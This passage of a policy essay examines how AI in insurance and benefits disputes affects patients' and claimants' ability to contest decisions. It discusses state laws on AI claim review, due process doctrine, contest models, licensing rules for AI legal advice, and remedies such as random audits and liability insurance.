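| **Alabama** | October 1, 2026 | Decisions must reflect the patient's own history. Insurers disclose their use of AI and certify every year that they check its accuracy. |
| **Colorado** | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional reviews denials for medical necessity. Insurers audit the AI's accuracy. |
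| **Georgia** | January 1, 2027 | A licensed provider must review and approve every AI-assisted denial. |
| **Utah** | January 1, 2027 | Insurers tell patients, doctors and the state when they use AI. Reviewers must use independent judgment. |
| **Illinois** | January 1, 2028 | A person must make or review every decision to downcode. |

Most of these laws regulate the reviewer, and several require insurers to check or report on their AI. Neither list includes a right for patients to test the tool themselves, though regulators can sometimes do it for them. An earlier Texas law lets the insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated system at any time. Maryland's commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in denials, which might expose a faulty algorithm even if no patient complained.

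California has taken a different approach for businesses in general. From January 2027, consumers there can opt out of some automated decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer, according to DLA Piper (2026). The value of that appeal to consumers will depend on how careful the reviewer is.

### A decision before harm occurs

In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. It retreated from this in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The court decided that a written process was enough before the cutoff, with a full hearing afterwards. It reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, that medical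 reports usually settle these cases, and that Eldridge would get back pay if he won.

Courts still use the three considerations from *Mathews*. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. In simplified form, a safeguard is worth requiring if:

reduction in the risk of a mistake × harm from a mistake > cost of the safeguard

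Suppose wrongly cutting a disabled woman's home care does $5,000 of harm. A hearing that lowers the risk of a mistake by 5 percentage points is worth $250, so an agency could object to holding one that costs $600. A notice that sets out her answers and the calculation might lower the risk by only 2 points, which is worth $100, but software can print it for almost nothing, so the agency would struggle to justify leaving it out. Judges don't work with such exact numbers, but the example shows why automation should make it easier to win a right to reasons and records, even if it doesn't help anyone get an earlier hearing.

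Private plans must generally decide urgent appeals within 72 hours. A plan must also give a patient enough warning to appeal before it ends treatment it has already approved. A chatbot is useful under deadlines this short because a patient might otherwise spend most of the time writing the appeal.

### Correction for others treated alike

An institution can settle with everyone who complains and still leave a faulty system running. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 campaigns, lawsuits and other challenges to AI. It found that institutions often denied responsibility, claimed trade secrecy, delayed promised reforms, or made exceptions for individuals while resisting wider changes.

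Idaho did several of these things after it cut the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. It called its budget formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the people affected argued that the state had violated due process by denying them a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system, but the state had not fully carried it out when Pi and colleagues wrote, fourteen years into the dispute. Britain's government, by contrast, dropped an algorithm for grading school exams in 2020, the same year it was used. The harm was obvious, and the government could easily use teachers' grades instead.

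In the United States, a class action can correct decisions for a whole group, but human review of those decisions can make one harder to bring. Two Black homeowners accuse the insurer State Farm of scrutinizing Black customers' claims more closely. The company admits using automated tools to route claims and flag possible fraud, but argues that employees decided each claim individually. If a court agrees, the homeowners may have to sue one by one, because a class action must challenge a common policy or practice.

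When a regulator brings a case, patients don't each have to discover that their claims were denied automatically and prove that the automation was at fault. The US Department of Labor accused a company that runs employers' health plans of automatically denying claims in bulk, without checking whether each patient needed the care. KFF reports that the company settled by setting up a fund to compensate the patients whose claims it had wrongly denied.

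### Who falls outside the state laws

Most workers with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself. The federal law ERISA exempts these plans from most state insurance laws, and KFF expects it would also block state rules on AI in claims review. A patient in Utah with a self-funded plan could therefore have no right to know that it used AI, while a neighbor with an individual policy would have that right.

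The federal government may also weaken state laws for everyone else. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI and set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. According to PYMNTS, Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School suggested that the power to override state laws generally belongs to Congress. Even so, NHeLP's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that states may drop protections for patients to avoid a conflict with the federal government.

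Whether state rules on AI decisions survive depends largely on the wording of any federal law. A House draft from June would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). States could probably still enforce a rule on how an insurer uses a finished model to deny care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws, apparently more broadly. The administration has said that states should keep their general consumer protection laws, but it hasn't specified whether a requirement for human review of AI denials counts as one.

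In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the incoming Congress to favor heavier regulation of AI and President Trump to resist it with his veto. If Congress and the president can't agree, the state laws will stay in force for the people they cover, and workers in self-funded plans will still have to rely on ERISA's "full and fair" review.

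## Deciding whether safety restrictions add to institutional power, and what to change

Providers restrict their models to prevent harm, but a restriction may also entrench institutions by keeping useful help from the people they decide about. For this to be a good reason to lift the restriction, five things have to be true:

- The restriction applies to the affected person.
- It doesn't apply to the institution, or the institution can easily meet its conditions.
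- The person has no good substitute.
- The lost help would have changed the result.
- The restriction prevents too little harm to be worth that loss.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to broader fears that AI will concentrate power. It argues that concentrated access alone doesn't establish lasting disempowerment, and that one also has to explain how the resulting influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

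### A simple model of the contest

Whether lost help changes a result depends partly on what the other side has. Economists often model lawsuits as contests, using a formula that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. With AI added, the person's chance of winning is:

*ax* / (*ax* + *by*)

Here *x* is the person's effort and *y* is the institution's. AI multiplies the person's effort by *a* and the institution's by *b*. A multiplier of 1 means no gain, and a multiplier of 3 means one hour of work achieves what used to take three. Suppose a patient puts 10 hours into a dispute and the insurer puts in 40.

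| Who gains from AI | *a* | *b* | Calculation | Patient's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither side** | 1 | 1 | 10 / (10 + 40) | 20% |
| **Both sides equally** | 3 | 3 | 30 / (30 + 120) | 20% |
| **Only the patient** | 3 | 1 | 30 / (30 + 40) | 43% |
| **Only the insurer** | 1 | 3 | 10 / (10 + 120) | 8% |
| **Both, but a restriction reduces the patient's gain** | 2 | 3 | 20 / (20 + 120) | 14% |

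Equal gains cancel because only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. They don't save money either. Let *x* and *y* be in dollars, and let both sides have the same amount, *V*, at stake. The person keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected winnings:

*abyV* / (*ax* + *by*)² = 1

The institution's condition is the same with *x* in place of *y*, so both spend *abV* / (*a* + *b*)². When *a* and *b* are equal, that is a quarter of *V*, however good the AI is. In a $10,000 dispute, each side then spends $2,500 with or without AI, and AI only lets them produce more documents for the money, which is the arms race Curl and colleagues expect.

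An insurer worried about other cases has more at stake than the patient. If it has four times as much at stake, it spends four times as much, which gives the 20% in the table.

The simple formula leaves out the merits. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, add them by assuming that each side can exploit the weak part of the other's arguments. With the AI multipliers included, the person's chance is:

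[*s* × *ax* + (1 − *t*) × *by*] / (*ax* + *by*)

The strength of the person's arguments is *s* and the strength of the institution's is *t*, both between ½ and 1. However much anyone spends, the person's chance stays between 1 − *t* and *s*. If the patient has a strong case (*s* = 0.9) and the insurer a weak one (*t* = 0.6), the patient's chance is 50% without AI, 61% if only the patient gains from AI, and 44% if only the insurer does. One-sided AI still matters, but half as much as in the table.

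The effect of unequal AI access also depends on who decides the case. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) models a court that starts with a belief and updates it on the evidence. The result depends on the truth, the court's biases and each side's resources. This court takes the evidence at face value, whereas many benefits hearing officers question witnesses themselves. If an officer finds the right answer unaided in half of all cases, AI can affect only the other half. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001), whether outcomes are just depends on how much the parties' effort affects the result compared with true fault. Reducing the influence of effort is therefore an alternative to giving people better AI.

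The model's most serious omission is the people who never contest a decision. When *x* is zero, the chance of winning is also zero, even with an excellent chatbot. Katz, who applied this kind of model to litigation in 1988, warned that cases that reach trial may differ systematically from those that don't. A chatbot may help most by persuading someone to spend the first hour on an appeal, but in the formula AI only multiplies hours already spent.

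### Downloadable models as a substitute

Some developers let anyone download a model and run it on their own computer. The developer's license may forbid certain uses, but the developer can't see what the user asks or cut off access. If a restriction on ChatGPT or Claude were the only thing keeping a patient from good help, the patient could use a downloadable model instead.

Downloading a model doesn't guarantee more forthcoming answers. Anyone can download DeepSeek R1 or Llama 3.3 70B, but in the audit by Escher and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 gave specific legal advice far more often. Llama 3.3 70B also needs more memory than most laptops have. Its 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, take up 35 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Smaller models fit but are weaker, and Zhu and colleagues warn that consumers whose devices run small models could lose money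 when they negotiate with merchants that use large ones. A patient can rent access to a large downloadable model from a hosting company, but then has to accept that company's terms.

*Agentic Inequality* points out that once a model is free to download, computing power, engineering and expertise limit what users can do with it, and richer users have more of all three. The insurer can also download the same model, which raises *b* as well as *a* in the contest formula. Downloadable models can therefore close a gap that restrictions cause, but not one that comes from data or staff.

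Models that people run themselves may be most useful for confidential documents. A judge barred Archie Morgan, a self-represented litigant, from putting his former employer's files into ordinary chatbots, but he could run a model that sends nothing to anyone. That seems to meet the purpose of the order, but the judge wrote her conditions as terms of a contract with an AI provider, so he would be wise to ask her first. A legal-aid office with technical staff could do this routinely, though a nursing-home patient who has to appeal by noon tomorrow probably could not.

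### Restrictions on legal and medical advice

The argument that safety restrictions add to institutional power is weak for people who ask a chatbot about their own case. Leading models almost never refuse ordinary medical questions and often give specific legal advice, and OpenAI's rule on licensed advice now covers only tools offered to others.

The argument that safety restrictions add to institutional power is much stronger for restrictions on the organizations that help people. An insurer already employs doctors and lawyers, so a rule that requires a licensed professional costs it little, while a small nonprofit may have to hire one or close its service. Curl and colleagues describe Upsolve, a New York nonprofit that trained volunteers to help people fill out the state's form for answering a debt lawsuit. The form asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches," a defense based on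 the other side's unreasonable delay. Upsolve asked a federal court to protect the volunteers from licensing law and won at first, but an appeals court threw out the ruling. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, so help from a volunteer or a chatbot could plausibly change results.

New York's chatbot bill could have the same effect. In Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), the law professor Oliver Roberts shows that the bill covered any "substantive response" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it, even from a chatbot that said clearly that it was not a lawyer. Its sponsors present it more narrowly, as a ban on impersonating professionals, and a defense quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *New York’s Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism* (2026) says that users could still ask chatbots for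 general information and advice.

Roberts also found that the bill exempted developers that license their models to others. If a tenants' group built a chatbot on a licensed model, the group could be liable but the model's developer would not. Sateesh Nori, who helped build such a chatbot, Roxanne AI, predicts in City Limits that companies selling AI to law firms would cope with the bill while nonprofits would not. He has an interest in the outcome, but his reasoning is sound. The Senate amended the bill in May, so some of these objections may no longer apply.

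The case for restrictions depends on how much harm they prevent. In a draft report for the Utah Supreme Court (2026), a working group notes that prosecutions for unlicensed practice are rare and that lawyers report it more often than consumers do. This suggests that the rules partly protect lawyers' business. The evidence doesn't show that bad advice is rare, because people who get it may never learn that it was bad.

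*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives an example of harm a user can't foresee. An airline owes a man $50 for a canceled flight, and he uses a $10 AI tool to file a claim. If the tool cites a made-up case, the court may penalize him. Even a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty, like the one a Missouri court imposed, would cost him $100 on average, twice what the airline owes him. Requiring legal tools to check their citations might prevent this, but banning false credentials wouldn't.

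Restrictions may also spare companies some baseless lawsuits, but AI's effect on the number of such suits is uncertain. *AI and the law* (2024) models a plaintiff with no case who sues in the hope of a settlement. AI makes the suit cheaper to file but also cheaper to defend. Suppose the plaintiff demands $2,000. A company that would spend $3,000 on its defense may settle, but if AI cuts that cost to $1,500, fighting the suit is cheaper than settling, and the plaintiff has less reason to sue.

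### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic's exception for foreign intelligence analysis applies only to institutions, but it does not show that safety restrictions add to their power over the people they decide about. A person challenging a benefits decision has no use for such analysis, and there is no evidence that benefits agencies have a comparable exception for their own work.

If an agency refused someone a visa because of intelligence analysis, that person would have a more serious complaint. But permission to run the same kind of analysis would not help much, because the applicant doesn't have the intelligence reports. The applicant needs to see the evidence, or have an independent official see it, and also needs a reviewer who can reverse the refusal.

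Giving everyone the same permissions could widen the gap. If a provider dropped its restrictions for everyone, as the Pentagon demanded for its own use of Claude, the government would gain more than the people it decides about, because it has more data and more power to act on the results. If an exception is dangerous, the remedy is to narrow it.

### Early access to the strongest models

When a provider restricts its strongest model to selected organizations, the public has to use the previous one. That is probably good enough for most appeals, because a missing record or a careless reviewer is a bigger problem than the quality of the draft.

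In bargaining, a small difference between models may matter more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had AI agents negotiate supply deals. When GPT-5.2 faced the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 made more money as both buyer and seller. Bargaining style also mattered. Three companies' top models bargained differently, and Qwen3-Max gave up a lot of money as a seller. It earned $315 selling to Gemini-3-Pro, which earned $587 as the seller. A settlement negotiator with the newest model might still do worse than one whose model holds out longer.

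Selective release can prevent serious harm. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and helping a patient write a slightly better letter is a poor reason to release such a model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) studies this tradeoff in computer security and concludes that tight restrictions greatly reduce misuse but can leave poorer organizations exposed while rich ones defend themselves with AI. A legal-aid office that holds clients' records could be among those left exposed, so the entrenchment argument is stronger in computer security than in disputes over care or benefits. A provider could address much of this concern by including small organizations in the early release and setting a date for wider access.

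### Four views on who should get what

Supporters of equal access see AI as close to a public service. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that subscriptions and usage limits distribute "cognitive and informational advantages according to purchasing power." *Agentic Inequality* discusses the more modest idea of "universal basic agency," which would entitle everyone to a useful AI agent, even if others have better ones.

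A guaranteed minimum works well when the person has to meet a fixed standard, such as proving 80 hours of work a month to keep Medicaid. It works less well in a contest. If the minimum doubles a patient's effort while AI multiplies the insurer's by six, the patient's chance of winning in the simple model falls from 20% to about 8%, even though the patient has better AI than before.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes matching access to accountability. Anyone could use limited models anonymously, users of stronger ones would register, and only vetted organizations would get the most capable. Vetting is reasonable where the risk is hacking or weapons, but it favors institutions, which have compliance staff and a record to inspect. It also doesn't test how an institution treats the people it makes decisions about. An insurer can be safe with a hacking tool and still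 treat its patients badly. The paper also warns against using fears about the strongest systems to justify restricting low-risk ones, which is a good argument for leaving help with appeals open to everyone.

People who want to protect vulnerable users, including the sponsors of New York's bill, point out that laypeople often can't recognize bad advice. Curl and colleagues quote the New York Bar Association's warning that chatbots "now hover on the line of unauthorized practice of law." Amir and colleagues also worry about users but disagree with the usual remedy. They argue that when an AI tool serves most people well, its provider has little reason to fix the failures that ruin a few, and that requiring a lawyer to check everything would make the tool too expensive for those who need it.

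The remaining view is that records and review matter more than models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* leans toward this view, since it finds neither concentrated nor wide access automatically safe and emphasizes accountability and decisions people can contest. Curl and colleagues want judges to manage cases more actively, for instance by appointing a neutral expert instead of letting each side hire its own. In the contest model, such management makes each side's effort less decisive.

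For insurance and benefits, this last view is the most persuasive, because errors like the one in Arkansas's software don't show up in a notice. But access to AI still matters once the records arrive. If an agency had to send its data and calculation with each notice, an ordinary chatbot could check them in minutes. Access to AI help deserves more weight in court, because a person without a lawyer has to do much more of the work there.

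### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would fix | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal-permission terms** | Restrictions that apply to one side only | Little money, but the provider has to define the two sides of a dispute | The institution keeps its better data and staff. |
| **Supervised tools for legal aid and patient advocates** | The lack of a safe substitute | Reviewers' time | Reviewers are too few, or approve everything. |
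| **Licensing reform and sandboxes** | Laws that deter people and companies from offering help | Staff to vet services and collect data | Bad advice goes unnoticed. |
| **Liability insurance** | Harm to users, which is the main reason for restrictions | Premiums, which users ultimately pay | One flaw harms thousands of users at once. |
| **Publicly funded assistants** | The lack of an affordable substitute | Continuing public money | The government depends on one supplier, or the assistant is soft on agencies. |
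| **Penalties for reversed denials** | The insurer's gain from wrongful denials | Enforcement, and some unnecessary care | Insurers pay claims before a formal reversal. |

*Equal-permission terms* would let a person in a dispute use a model for anything the provider lets the other side use it for. For example, a patient could have Claude draft an appeal if the insurer may have it draft the denial. The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no such term, so there are no results to report. Adding one would cost little and would clear up the uncertainty about advice on one's own case, but it wouldn't affect nH Predict or any other software the institution runs itself. Courts could apply the same principle to confidential documents. A judge who lets a company's lawyers use AI on the files could make the company pay for a secure account for its opponent.

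*Supervised tools* keep a trained person between the AI and the client. Legal-aid workers who tried AI tools mostly found them helpful, but that study did not measure clients' results. Amir and colleagues object that human review is slow and expensive, though a rough calculation makes it look more affordable than they suggest. Nori says more than 2 million New Yorkers go to civil court without a lawyer each year. Spending 20 minutes on one document for each of them would take about 370 full-time lawyers, or about $28 a person if each lawyer cost $150,000 a year. But most cases need more than one document, and a reviewer who sees only the draft may miss facts the client left out.

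*Licensing reform* has the longest record. Utah and Arizona both loosened their rules. Utah used a "sandbox," which lets approved services operate under modified rules while the state watches for harm. According to Curl and colleagues, Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints in total. Lawyers and business groups still asked both states' supreme courts to limit the programs. Arizona refused, and its number of approved providers grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah raised its requirements, and its number of providers fell from 39 to 11.

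Utah's own working group cautions that the complaint data behind these results were thin and that nobody collects comparable data on ordinary lawyers. The sandbox had two full-time employees and no technology experts. It approved only one service with little or no lawyer involvement, and that service never launched. Meanwhile, language models became directly available to the public without Utah's permission. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether AI legal advice is safe.

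The group now proposes exempting legal software from the licensing rules if it carries certain disclaimers. That would remove much of the legal risk for a service like Roxanne AI, but it would protect users less, because knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't help them find the mistakes. Some companies already use disclaimers to avoid responsibility, and one expert told the group that these companies' broad liability waivers may break consumer protection law.

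Colorado chose a quicker route. EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026) reports that the state's regulator decided in September 2025 to give low priority to prosecuting developers of legal-help tools. The policy lasts three years and requires developers to explain how they handle confidential information and to take reasonable steps to limit errors. IAALS's *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a guide for other states, says regulators can adopt such a policy quickly and adjust it as the technology changes. But the policy binds only the regulator, so a private company could presumably still sue, as Nippon Life did in Illinois. Britain's government is more openly enthusiastic. Rose's *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (2026) reports that the government held up four companies as examples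 of AI improving access to justice, three of which are unregulated.

Growth in the number of providers is evidence of supply, and a low number of complaints is weak evidence of quality, but neither shows that more people win their cases. A state that reforms its rules should also record the outcomes of users' cases.

*Liability insurance* would pay users when an AI legal service makes a costly mistake. In an example from Amir and colleagues, an error gets a $5,000 small claim dismissed. The insurer pays the user $5,000, and the service covers $1,000 of that as a deductible. If this happened to one user in 200, the expected loss per user would be $5 for the service and $20 for the insurer, or $25 in total. Premiums would rise or fall with the error rate, so a careful service could charge less. Coverage would start with mistakes that are easy to prove, such as missed deadlines, and expand as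 insurers gained experience.

The idea is attractive because it compensates people who could never afford to sue the service, and it doesn't require a lawyer to read every document. But it is untested, and the payout in the example is too high. A $5,000 claim with a 40% chance of success was worth only $2,000, so paying the full amount could tempt people to file weak claims in the hope of an error. Insurance also works best when losses are independent. If an update made a model give the wrong filing deadline for one state, thousands of users could lose their cases in the same week, and a small insurer might be unable to pay. The insurer would need a reserve or a government backstop.

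*Publicly funded assistants* could serve people who can't pay or don't know which product to trust. *Agentic Inequality* leaves open whether governments should run such an assistant or subsidize private ones. It warns that relying on a single provider could weaken competition, and that governments have a mixed record with digital services. For benefits, the state would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be advising people on how to challenge its own decisions. Governments already pay independent legal-aid groups to give this kind of advice, and funding those groups to choose and run the assistant would reduce the conflict.

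*Penalties for reversed denials* don't depend on anyone's AI. They make wrongful denials less profitable, so fewer people need help. Medicare's WISeR trial has a mild version, in which a contractor returns its payment if the doctor wins an appeal, but CMS has not yet published the overturn rates that would help show whether this works. But any such penalty applies only when someone appeals. If few people do, the fine has to be very large to deter wrongful denials. An insurer can also avoid the fine by paying the most determined patients before a ruling.

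A regulator could instead fine insurers for errors found in a random audit of all denials. Suppose auditors check 5% of denials, and an insurer gains $2,000 from each wrongful one. Making the insurer repay the $2,000 and pay a $38,000 fine for each error found would cancel the gain on average, since 5% of $40,000 is $2,000. The insurer couldn't avoid the fines by settling with patients who complain, and the audit would also protect patients who never use a chatbot or file an appeal.
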